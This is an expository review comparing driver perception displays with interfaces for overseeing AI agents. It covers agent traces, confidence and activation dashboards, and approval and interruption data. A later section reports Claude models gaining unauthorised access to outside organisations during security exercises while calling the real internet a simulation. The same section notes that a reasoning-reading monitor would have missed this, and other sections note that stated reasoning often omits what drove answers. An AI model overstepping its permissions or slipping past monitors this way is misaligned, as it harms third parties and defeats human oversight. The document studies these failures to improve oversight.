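A frame around the wrong object can also distract screeners from a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysing data from 99 professional screeners. The simulated detector caught 75 per cent of bombs and raised false alarms on about 7 per cent of bags without bombs. One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another only on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third on both.

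Screeners missed more knives when the frame marked something else. They had good reason to search the rest of the image, because the detector was not designed to find knives and the researchers had told them that a false alarm might appear on a bag containing one. If the airport opened every bag with an alarm, the misplaced frame would do no harm, because staff could find the knife by hand.

Airports could also use a detector to decide which bags screeners don't need to see. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested such a system with 18 students in a simulated subway checkpoint. Hiding every bag the detector classified as safe would remove 30 per cent of the dangerous items from view when the detector was right 70 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent when it was right 90 per cent of the time. The students gave the arrangement their highest trust ratings with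 the most reliable detector, although only one of the five ratings differed significantly from those for the other displays.

Zhou also tested graded messages that showed the detector's level of confidence. With the most reliable detector, students who saw these messages had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the detector alone, so they would have done better by following the detector. The study had only six students at each level of reliability, so this result needs repeating.

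### Indicators for robot operators

Remote robot operators have more in common with level 2 drivers, because the robot moves by itself and the operator decides when to take over. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), people used a robot to search for victims in a mock disaster area. The robot followed a planned route, but the operator could switch to manual control at any time. Operators also had to compare pairs of three-dimensional shapes throughout, to imitate other demands on their attention.

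Each operator completed one run with a camera view, map and radiation readings, and another that added three "semantic indicators". These were scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity (such as personal belongings), radiation, and interference with the laser scanner the robot used to navigate. Unlike boxes, the scores summarised what the detections meant for the mission.

The 14 operators in the analysis switched between autonomous and manual control faster with the indicators (p = 0.040). They also reported a lower workload (p = 0.007) and more trust in their own understanding of the situation (p = 0.031). Their trust in the robotic system did not rise significantly (p = 0.080), and they did not find significantly more victims. None of the significant results would remain so after correcting for the 12 measures that Ruan and colleagues tested.

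The faster switching may have come partly from a sound that played whenever a score rose. The researchers had also advised operators to take manual control when the situation changed, so the indicators worked somewhat like a takeover request. Operators who respond quickly to such a signal may still react slowly to a change if the signal fails to appear, but the experiment did not test this. Unlike Brandt's study of remote assistants for automated cars, the experiment let people take control.

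### An unmarked tumour and an unboxed pedestrian

People who work with detection marks often miss more unmarked targets than they would without the marks. This can happen even when their trust is well calibrated, because the absence of a mark can be evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray has a 20 per cent chance of being cancer, and the software marks 85 per cent of cancers and 10 per cent of harmless shadows. If the shadow has no mark, the chance of cancer falls to 4 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.75). A perfectly calibrated radiologist would worry less about it and would occasionally miss a cancer as a result.

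How much reassurance a missing mark should give depends on how accurate the software is. In the test by Taib and colleagues, the software missed 35 per cent of the cancers and left only 30 per cent of the normal mammograms unmarked, so the absence of a correct mark was almost no evidence that a mammogram was normal. The readers could not have known this, because the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong.

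If a driver can plainly see a pedestrian, a missing box is evidence that the car has failed to detect them. It should make the driver more worried, whereas a missing mark on a faint shadow should usually make the radiologist less worried. The two cases are more alike when the driver has not yet noticed the hazard. A cyclist half hidden by a truck is as easy to overlook as a faint tumour, and boxes around everything else may draw the driver's eyes away.

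The experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which no hazard had a box, comes closest to testing whether boxes make drivers neglect unmarked hazards. The type of display did not significantly affect takeovers, so there was no clear sign of such neglect. However, the repeated failures may have had the same effect as a strong warning not to rely on the marks.

Searching first without marks and then with them helped Kunar's students, but this would be hard to do in a car. A mammogram stays the same between searches, while a driver who searches the road before seeing the boxes may have no time left to brake.

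## Displays for people who oversee language models and software agents

Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work mainly with text. A software agent is a language model that can also act, for example by clicking through websites or running commands on a computer. A person overseeing an agent is in much the same position as a level 2 driver. However, a driver can compare a box on the display with the road at a glance, while the overseer may have to open several web pages to check whether the agent read them correctly.

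### Perception outputs without a camera

Suppose a family asks an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save them money. The agent finds the ticket prices on the aquarium's website and concludes that the family lives outside the state, so no residents' discount applies. These conclusions are perception outputs. They describe the situation, as "pedestrian, here" does for a car, and the agent bases its calculation on them.

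Most of what an interface can show about an agent has a counterpart in driving:

| What the overseer sees | Example | Counterpart in a car |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has read | The ticket price it used, highlighted on the page | Box around a detected object |
| What it takes to be true | "Assumed that the family are not residents" | Box around a detected object |
| An estimate read from inside the model | "User's age: adult, 80%" | Box with a confidence score |
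| Its stated confidence | "I'm fairly sure of this total" | Confidence display |
| Its planned actions | A list of steps, or a command awaiting approval | Planned-path display |
| Its stated reasoning | A written account of how it chose a source | Nothing common; the nearest is a spoken reason for a takeover request |
| A question to the user | "Which day do you want to visit?" | Takeover request |

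A plain screenshot, like the image from a car's camera, shows what was available to the agent but not what the agent inferred from it, so it is not a perception output.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent error similar to a driving display drawing a box where there is no object. A person had added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the person read the log and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

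Omissions are harder to spot, as they are in a car. If an agent misses a website's tick box for residents, its log will contain nothing about residents. A list of the agent's assumptions can reveal the gap, but only if the software that writes the list detects the assumption.

### The cost of checking

Early experiments gave little evidence that explaining an AI's advice helps people spot its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) compared how people responded to AI advice with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they changed people's criterion more than their sensitivity.

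Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. One task was to find the way out of a maze. If the AI only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws the route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

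Verification cost is the time and effort it takes to find out whether an output is right. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things: the probability that the output is wrong (*p*), the share of errors that the check would catch (*q*), the cost of an error that gets through (*L*) and the cost of the check (*c*):

Net benefit of checking = *p* × *q* × *L* − *c*

Suppose that an agent gets one task in ten wrong, a check catches two errors in three, and an uncaught error takes 30 minutes to fix. Checking then saves an average of 2 minutes per task, so it is worthwhile only if the check takes less time than that. If the agent improves to one error in fifty tasks, the saving falls to 24 seconds. But if an uncaught error takes ten hours to fix, checking even this better agent saves 8 minutes per task.

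People who skip a check may have well-calibrated trust, because they may have judged that errors are too rare or too minor to be worth looking for. The danger is that, out of habit, they will also skip checks on the few tasks where an error would be serious.

A display can help by lowering *c* or raising *q*. For a driver, *c* is a short glance and *L* may be a life, so the check is nearly always worthwhile. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that checking an agent can take longer than doing the task by hand.

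### Following what an agent does on a computer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft that browses the web and runs code. Its interface lets people edit the agent's plan, watch its browser live, take over the browser and approve important actions. It also keeps a trace, a record of the agent's actions in text and screenshots.

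In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once with all these features and often ended up with the wrong result. When they asked how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save, 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the people affected noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

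The agent also assumed that the visitors were not Washington residents. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. A live view is of little use to people who work that way, just as a perception display is of little use to a driver watching a film.

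Participants found the trace too long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The checklist's contents made it the closest of the three to a perception display. Twelve people used each summary to judge whether finished answers were right.

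| | Flowchart | Linked text | Checklist and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong answers correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged right answers correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks, but participants' comments help to explain the pattern. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent misread a price in one of them. Similarly, a car's planned path can look sensible to a driver who hasn't noticed the pedestrian in it.

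### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with the full trace. Each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots, with highlights showing what the agent had relied on. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong.

The paper reports that overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent. The averages it gives for each type of answer make it possible to work out how many answers people judged correctly:

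| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. Accuracy improved only because people no longer rejected two right answers. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed students how software had arrived at its advice. In the agent study, people also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

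These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in confidence ranges from almost zero to very large, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a difference in how well the two interfaces support checking.

The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark. An automatically generated checklist could have the same fault. Like a box on a car's display, a check mark next to one requirement is no evidence that the agent has handled the others well. Participants tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed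 errors elsewhere.

Involving users earlier does not necessarily help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaole He and others in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people supervised screen-using agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance into giving away personal data. Some supervisors failed because they were following the conversation with the agent instead of the website, and others because they missed details in a reduced view of the page. Similarly, a driver who watches a miniature scene on the dashboard can miss something on the road.

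People may also be unaware of how much they miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), users rated how noticeable various agent failures would be. Those who thought a failure was plausible but said they had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than those who had. Some people in the first group may have had such a failure without realising it. The paper recommends that interfaces compare what the agent is doing with what the user expected, because raw records leave that comparison to the user.

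### Visible reasoning and stated confidence

Many chatbots can display their reasoning, the intermediate text they produce on the way to an answer. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) review research on these displays in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They report that visible reasoning made people trust the model more and follow its advice more readily when the reasoning was correct. But people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, not on how good its reasoning was. Explanations increased trust even when they misrepresented how the model had reached its answer. When the reasoning was presented as a diagram they could edit, users felt more in control and became more aware of the model's assumptions.

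A model's stated reasoning will not help people catch the errors that matter most, which are plausible but wrong answers, if they judge the reasoning by whether they like the conclusion. Reasoning can make an answer easier to check if it includes a step the reader can verify, such as a sum or a quotation. A fluent paragraph about having consulted reliable sources contains no such step. The stated reasoning may also not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

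According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), people without technical training generally prefer signals of a model's confidence and context to an account of its internal workings. But the students in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues followed highly confident advice more readily even when it was wrong. An interface without a confidence display can still suggest a level of confidence. One user of the Magentic-UI checklist complained that it had no measure of confidence, so every check mark looked 100 per cent certain.

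Users can also feel that their trust is well calibrated when it is not, so asking them whether a display has helped them judge the system is a poor test of the display. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted an AI system more were also more likely to believe that their trust matched its performance. The survey did not measure how well the systems performed, so it could not distinguish well-calibrated users from overconfident ones, who would give the same answers.

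### A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, the closest parallel to a car's perception display. While a person chats with a language model, this dashboard shows the model's estimates of the person's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. These estimates can affect the model's answers but do not normally appear in them.

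The estimates come from the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network calculates as it processes text. Chen and colleagues used an open model called LLaMa2Chat-13B. They first generated thousands of conversations in which a language model played users with known characteristics. After the user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded 5,120 activations at its final word. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each activation a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

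*P* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂₀*x*₅₁₂₀), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the probe for "female" has a weighted sum of 0, the probability is 50 per cent, and a sum of 1.4 gives 80 per cent. On generated conversations not used to train them, the probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. With real people, they were right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time after six exchanges.

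A box on a car's display comes directly from the detector, but an entry on the chatbot's dashboard comes from a probe, a separate piece of software that interprets the model. A wrong entry could mean that the model's estimate of the user is wrong or that the probe has misread the model. To test whether the estimates affected the chatbot's answers, the researchers changed the corresponding activations. The chatbot had first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. They made these changes with separately trained probes, which worked better for this purpose than the probes that produced the readings.

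Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They could easily check what it showed about them, since they knew their own age and gender. One man received suggestions for dresses and could see on the dashboard that the model had classified him as a woman. A driver might similarly see a wrong label on an object and understand why the car was behaving oddly.

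Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its estimates about them were right. Chen and colleagues conclude that users calibrated their trust to the accuracy of those estimates. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one part of the system, since a chatbot can estimate a user's age correctly and still recommend a hotel that has closed.

A correct estimate can even make the answers worse. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and several participants noticed more detailed answers when they did the same. These discoveries often reduced their trust, with good reason. Participants made them by using the controls to compare answers, which a display alone would not have allowed. The study relied on interviews and questionnaires and did not test whether the dashboard helped people reject bad advice.

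### Later tests of internal-state displays

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, suggests that live dashboards could help users calibrate their trust and spot errors, and could warn them when safety-relevant features become active. Few researchers have tested this with ordinary users. Of the interfaces compared in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, only TalkTuner and two designs from the MIT Media Lab were for people without technical training.

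The MIT displays show the chatbot's character rather than what it has inferred about the user. A circular chart shows how strongly the chatbot's activations point towards traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A comparable display in a car would show how aggressively the car was about to drive, not what it had detected.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Some saw a chart before they talked to their chatbot. They rated its helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7, but they revised their instructions about as often as the people without it, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

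The evidence for the paper's conclusion that the chart increased trust is weak. Trust averaged 5.6 out of 7 with the chart and 5.1 without it (p = 0.042), but the group with the chart had already reported somewhat more trust at the start, and the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

The 2026 experiment by Karny and colleagues was larger and tested understanding directly. Its 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first without a display. In the second, one group still had no display, another saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed with every message, along with a graph of how a selected trait had developed.

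After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on six traits. The researchers compared the ratings with the average scores from the model's activations:

Calibration error = √(average of (rating − internal score)² over the six traits)

Both used a scale from −1 to 1. Without a display, the error was between 0.6 and 0.7, and talking to the chatbot made it slightly larger than when people had only read the instructions. The displays reduced it by about a third of a standard deviation, and the live chart was significantly better than the fixed one (p = 0.037). People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, although they were no more accurate, while people with a display did not become more confident.

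These results depend on whether the internal scores are right, because Karny and colleagues judged participants' ratings against the same scores that the display showed them. One participant described a chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The chatbot's internal empathy score had been negative throughout, so this counted as a large error, though Karny and colleagues agree that the replies read as supportive on the surface. The participant missed a warning if the score captured a real coldness that would later affect the replies, but was otherwise right to ignore the display.

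The researchers checked the scores by writing instructions that called for different levels of each trait, and the scores followed those levels closely. But when they sent messages designed to make an ordinary assistant more sycophantic, the sycophancy score rose by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. Either the messages failed to make the assistant more sycophantic, or the display would hardly change even if the assistant became more sycophantic.

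Like the simulator drivers who learned that the car could not recognise motorcycles, the participants gained a more accurate idea of what the system had registered, at least by its own measurements. Neither MIT experiment tested whether people would reject bad advice or end a harmful conversation.

### How often people approve, interrupt and stop agents

Some of the best data on intervention come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code. The agent can display a command and wait for the user's approval before running it. This permission request is a planned-action display, and it lets the user read the command without searching for it in a long trace.

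According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That alone does not establish over-reliance, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, the interface replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command.

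Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the timing at random, so the testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways. But the decline fits Carsten and Martens's expectation that drivers' attention fades when very little goes wrong.

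Checking a request took little effort, since testers only had to read a short command and know what it did. But they also had little to gain from checking, because after 50 harmless requests they had little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous, and a mistake would not have damaged their own work. Programmers may take more care with their own code, although they also see many more requests.

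Anthropic used the results to argue for its own product, an automated check that now decides on most commands in place of the user. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, but a check that blocked every command would have caught all of them. The article does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check rejected in this study, so it provides evidence of over-reliance but not of under-reliance.

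Users look more critically at plans than at commands, and reject 39 per cent of plans. An agent presents far fewer plans than commands, and users can compare a plan with what they want without investigating anything. Some rejections probably reflect a change of mind or a preference for another approach rather than an error the user caught.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

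| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would make experienced users more like level 2 drivers. But people who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the next request. The rise in interruptions could therefore result from giving up approvals rather than from closer attention. Users who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

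Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of the rest had little to do with errors. For example, some users already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. These categories come from Claude's own classification of the conversations.

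The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the agent has some idea of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Like takeover requests, these questions alert people only when the system issues them. In the aquarium example, the agent estimated a price it could not find, and half of the people concerned never realised there was anything to ask about.

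The usage data don't show which interruptions were needed or which failures users missed. To measure calibration, Anthropic would have to compare interruptions with an independent judgement of whether each turn was going wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union will require some AI systems to support human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. It does not cover every chatbot or programming agent. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

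- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not specify what the interface must show. A provider could use a perception display, a confidence display or neither, as long as people can oversee the system effectively. UN Regulation 171 gives carmakers a similar choice.

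These rules do not apply yet. The amendment published in July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

Awareness of automation bias may be the hardest of these requirements to turn into better oversight. Some drivers on the Swedish test track crashed even though they knew their car's limits. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The organisation that uses a system decides how many cases each overseer reviews and how much time they have. Even a provider that supplies a clear interface and a stop button cannot prevent an employer from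 giving each reviewer hundreds of cases a day.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. If each reviewer independently caught 60 per cent of false matches, the two together would catch 84 per cent. But the second review would add much less if the same display misled both reviewers. The article sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, and does not explicitly require providers to measure that share.

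## Where the comparison between drivers and AI overseers breaks down

Companies that build interfaces for overseers can draw on far more research about drivers than about people who supervise software agents. The best reason to borrow from the driving research is that some human tendencies are the same whether the machine is a car or a language model. People watch less closely when little goes wrong, trust a system more after each uneventful hour, and learn its limits mainly by encountering them. Claude Code's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and even experienced mammogram readers missed more cancers when software had failed to mark them.

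Whether a display can make up for these habits depends on the machine and the task, and here drivers and overseers differ.

### An agent that takes a live system for a test copy

Programmers often let an agent work on a test copy of a system, where a mistake harms nobody. If the agent misidentifies the live system as the test copy, it may delete real data while following a plan that would be sensible in a test. This is a perception error, like a car classifying a pedestrian as a shadow.

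*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

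A missed pedestrian leaves a gap on a car's screen. A list of the agent's assumptions would have no visible gap, because the wrong entry, "this is a simulation", would appear in place of a correct one such as "this server belongs to a real company". The overseer would also have had good reason to believe the wrong entry, since the instructions said much the same thing.

How easily an overseer could spot the error would depend on what the screen showed:

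| Possible display | What the overseer would see | Chance of spotting the error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's assumptions | "This is a simulation" | Poor, because it matches the instructions |
| Replies from the systems the agent contacts | Signs of a real service | Better, for someone who reads them with an open mind |
| Outside organisations contacted, listed by separate software | The name of a real company | Best, if the list is short |

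An experiment by Anthropic supports the second row. The researchers took each reply that Mythos 5 had received and showed it in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the replies probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, or 1 per cent of its actions. A reader who had not spent hours treating the environment as a simulation could therefore see the evidence. These readers were AI models, so the experiment does not establish how well a person would have done.

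Overseers may do worse when they see the agent's reasoning alongside the evidence. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Overseers may be more likely to catch this kind of error if they see the evidence before the agent's interpretation of it.

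### A second view of the scene

Drivers can see the road through the windscreen without relying on the car's software, and they need no special training to recognise a pedestrian.

Some overseers also have a second source of evidence. A radiologist can check a mark against the scan, and users of the TalkTuner dashboard knew their own age and gender. The comparison with drivers holds for these people. It weakens when the second source takes time or expertise to consult, such as a web page the agent has read or a technical reply from a server. It fails when the overseer has only the agent's own record. A summary or checklist made from that record adds no independent evidence, however clear it is.

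An agent often writes the account its overseer relies on, whereas a driver can see the road through the windscreen without relying on the car's software. The driver's view is not always good enough either, since in fog the driver and the camera may both miss the same pedestrian.

### Missed objects, bad plans and wrong aims

Perception displays reveal when a car or an AI agent has missed a fact, but not when its plan is bad. Agents can also keep pursuing a task when they should stop. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and it has no close parallel in driving.

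To find out what had caused the behaviour, the researchers reran parts of three incidents with altered evidence. The results differed between the models:

| Model | What its reasoning said | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | The targets were simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It always stopped when researchers added a statement to its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they added that the internet was simulated |
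| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Stronger signs of a real system made it mention that possibility more often, but did not significantly change its actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised this |

An explicit correction of the perception error would have been enough for the internal research model. With the original evidence, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the original stop may have been due to chance.

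For Mythos 5, a better perception display might have changed little. At one point, the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns, and in about 88 per cent when signs of a real system were added. The model still took actions outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet.

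Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that the company was real, so a display reading "real company" would have been accurate, but the attack would have gone ahead anyway. A driver would face the same problem if the display correctly drew a box around a stopped vehicle that the car is not designed to brake for.

Cars also have to weigh one aim against another. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, describes a car that must either drive through a large puddle or cross into the oncoming lane. The car can detect both correctly and still make a choice that the driver dislikes. But a car's choices concern a narrow task, and the driver sees the result immediately. An agent's instructions may not specify which systems it is allowed to act on, as happened in all four incidents, so its overseer has to judge whether an action is permitted as well as whether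 it will work.

### Whether the display shows what the system acts on

A display is faithful if it shows the information that actually determines what the system does. In a traditional modular car, a perception display is faithful almost by design:

- **Modular:** camera → detector → list of objects → planner → steering and speed
- **End-to-end:** camera → one neural network → steering and speed, with boxes as an optional extra output

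In a modular car, the display and the planner use the same list of detected objects. If a cyclist is missing from the list, the planner can't respond to them. In an end-to-end car, one network turns camera images directly into steering and speed. Engineers can also train it to produce boxes that mark objects on the display, but the steering and speed need not depend on those boxes. The screen could then omit a cyclist the car is about to avoid, which would alarm the driver for no reason. More dangerously, it could show a cyclist the car won't respond to.

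Tesla has moved to an end-to-end system. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy said the network no longer detects vehicles or road boundaries as an explicit step, and that only its control actions matter in the car. He called its other outputs "auxiliary", though he said they can help the network predict the right actions. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he compared them to reasoning traces that engineers can examine when the car does something wrong.

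Tesla's owner's manual describes highlighted objects as priorities that the system is "actively controlling for", which seems to suggest a closer link between the display and the car's control. Neither the manual nor the talks explain how the software chooses these objects, so drivers cannot know whether a highlight reflects the steering decision itself or a separate estimate of what matters.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a system that identifies objects in a more explicit step. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a system trained end to end that also produces structured representations such as objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that one module divides the scene into objects and passes them to the part that chooses the car's actions. Engineers can check whether this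 module has found everything it should. A second module interprets the scene as a whole and also informs the decision, so even in Waymo's system the objects are only part of what the car acts on.

Research systems vary in the same way. *GGDriver* (2026) describes UniAD as linking detection, tracking, prediction and planning in a chain. In ParaDrive, the planner works independently of the detection tasks, according to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026). Training a network to detect objects may make little difference to how well it drives. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports a baseline score of 83.6 on a driving benchmark with such training and 82.6 without it. A network trained without it may still represent objects internally, but it has not been trained to draw them.

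### Stated reasoning in cars and chatbots

Some experimental driving systems write out their reasoning before they choose a path, as many chatbots do before they answer. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether the path depends on this text. They built a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from real drives and trained models on versions of it with different information removed. Removing the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, while removing data about the car's own motion and navigation lowered them greatly. A model given neither camera images nor reasoning did at least as well as a model given both. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

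A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the car's path changes with it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define faithful reasoning this way. If a researcher replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car should turn right, even though the camera image still supports staying in lane.

Functional reasoning improves driving whether or not it reflects how the model chose its path. In a comparison of two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, further training often improved the path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

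Because the replacement test is hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check five links instead. For example, the scene description should match the image, and the path should match the stated manoeuvre. Each link scores 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it is not:

Consistency = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅

One inconsistency makes the product zero. A score of 1 does not prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a model could choose its path first and then write a consistent justification. Rewarding consistency still seems to have helped, since the resulting planner was about 1.6 times as responsive as an existing one to rare situations that the researchers had edited into images.

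Engineers can also force a system to act on the facts it reports. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), one model listed facts about the scene, such as a red light or the distance to the next required stop. A separate planner proposed paths, and a fixed rule removed any that contradicted those facts. A reviewer could therefore check the stated reason for each change to the car's path.

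On a difficult benchmark, the rule raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6. A control that changed the path in the same scenes without using the facts gained about 0.4 points. The 2.0-point difference suggests that the facts helped, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so it could be due to chance. With perfectly accurate facts, the advantage over a similar control was 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero.

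A faithful display can also be wrong. The stated fact matched the simulator in only 40 per cent of the scenes where the rule changed the path. The model also missed about a third of red lights in real images, and Jain and colleagues point out that a missed fact does not change the path. The reviewer would see no intervention and have no reason to look for one, just as a driver gets no alert in a silent failure.

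Language models have similar problems. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether models that use the hint mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20 per cent of the time.

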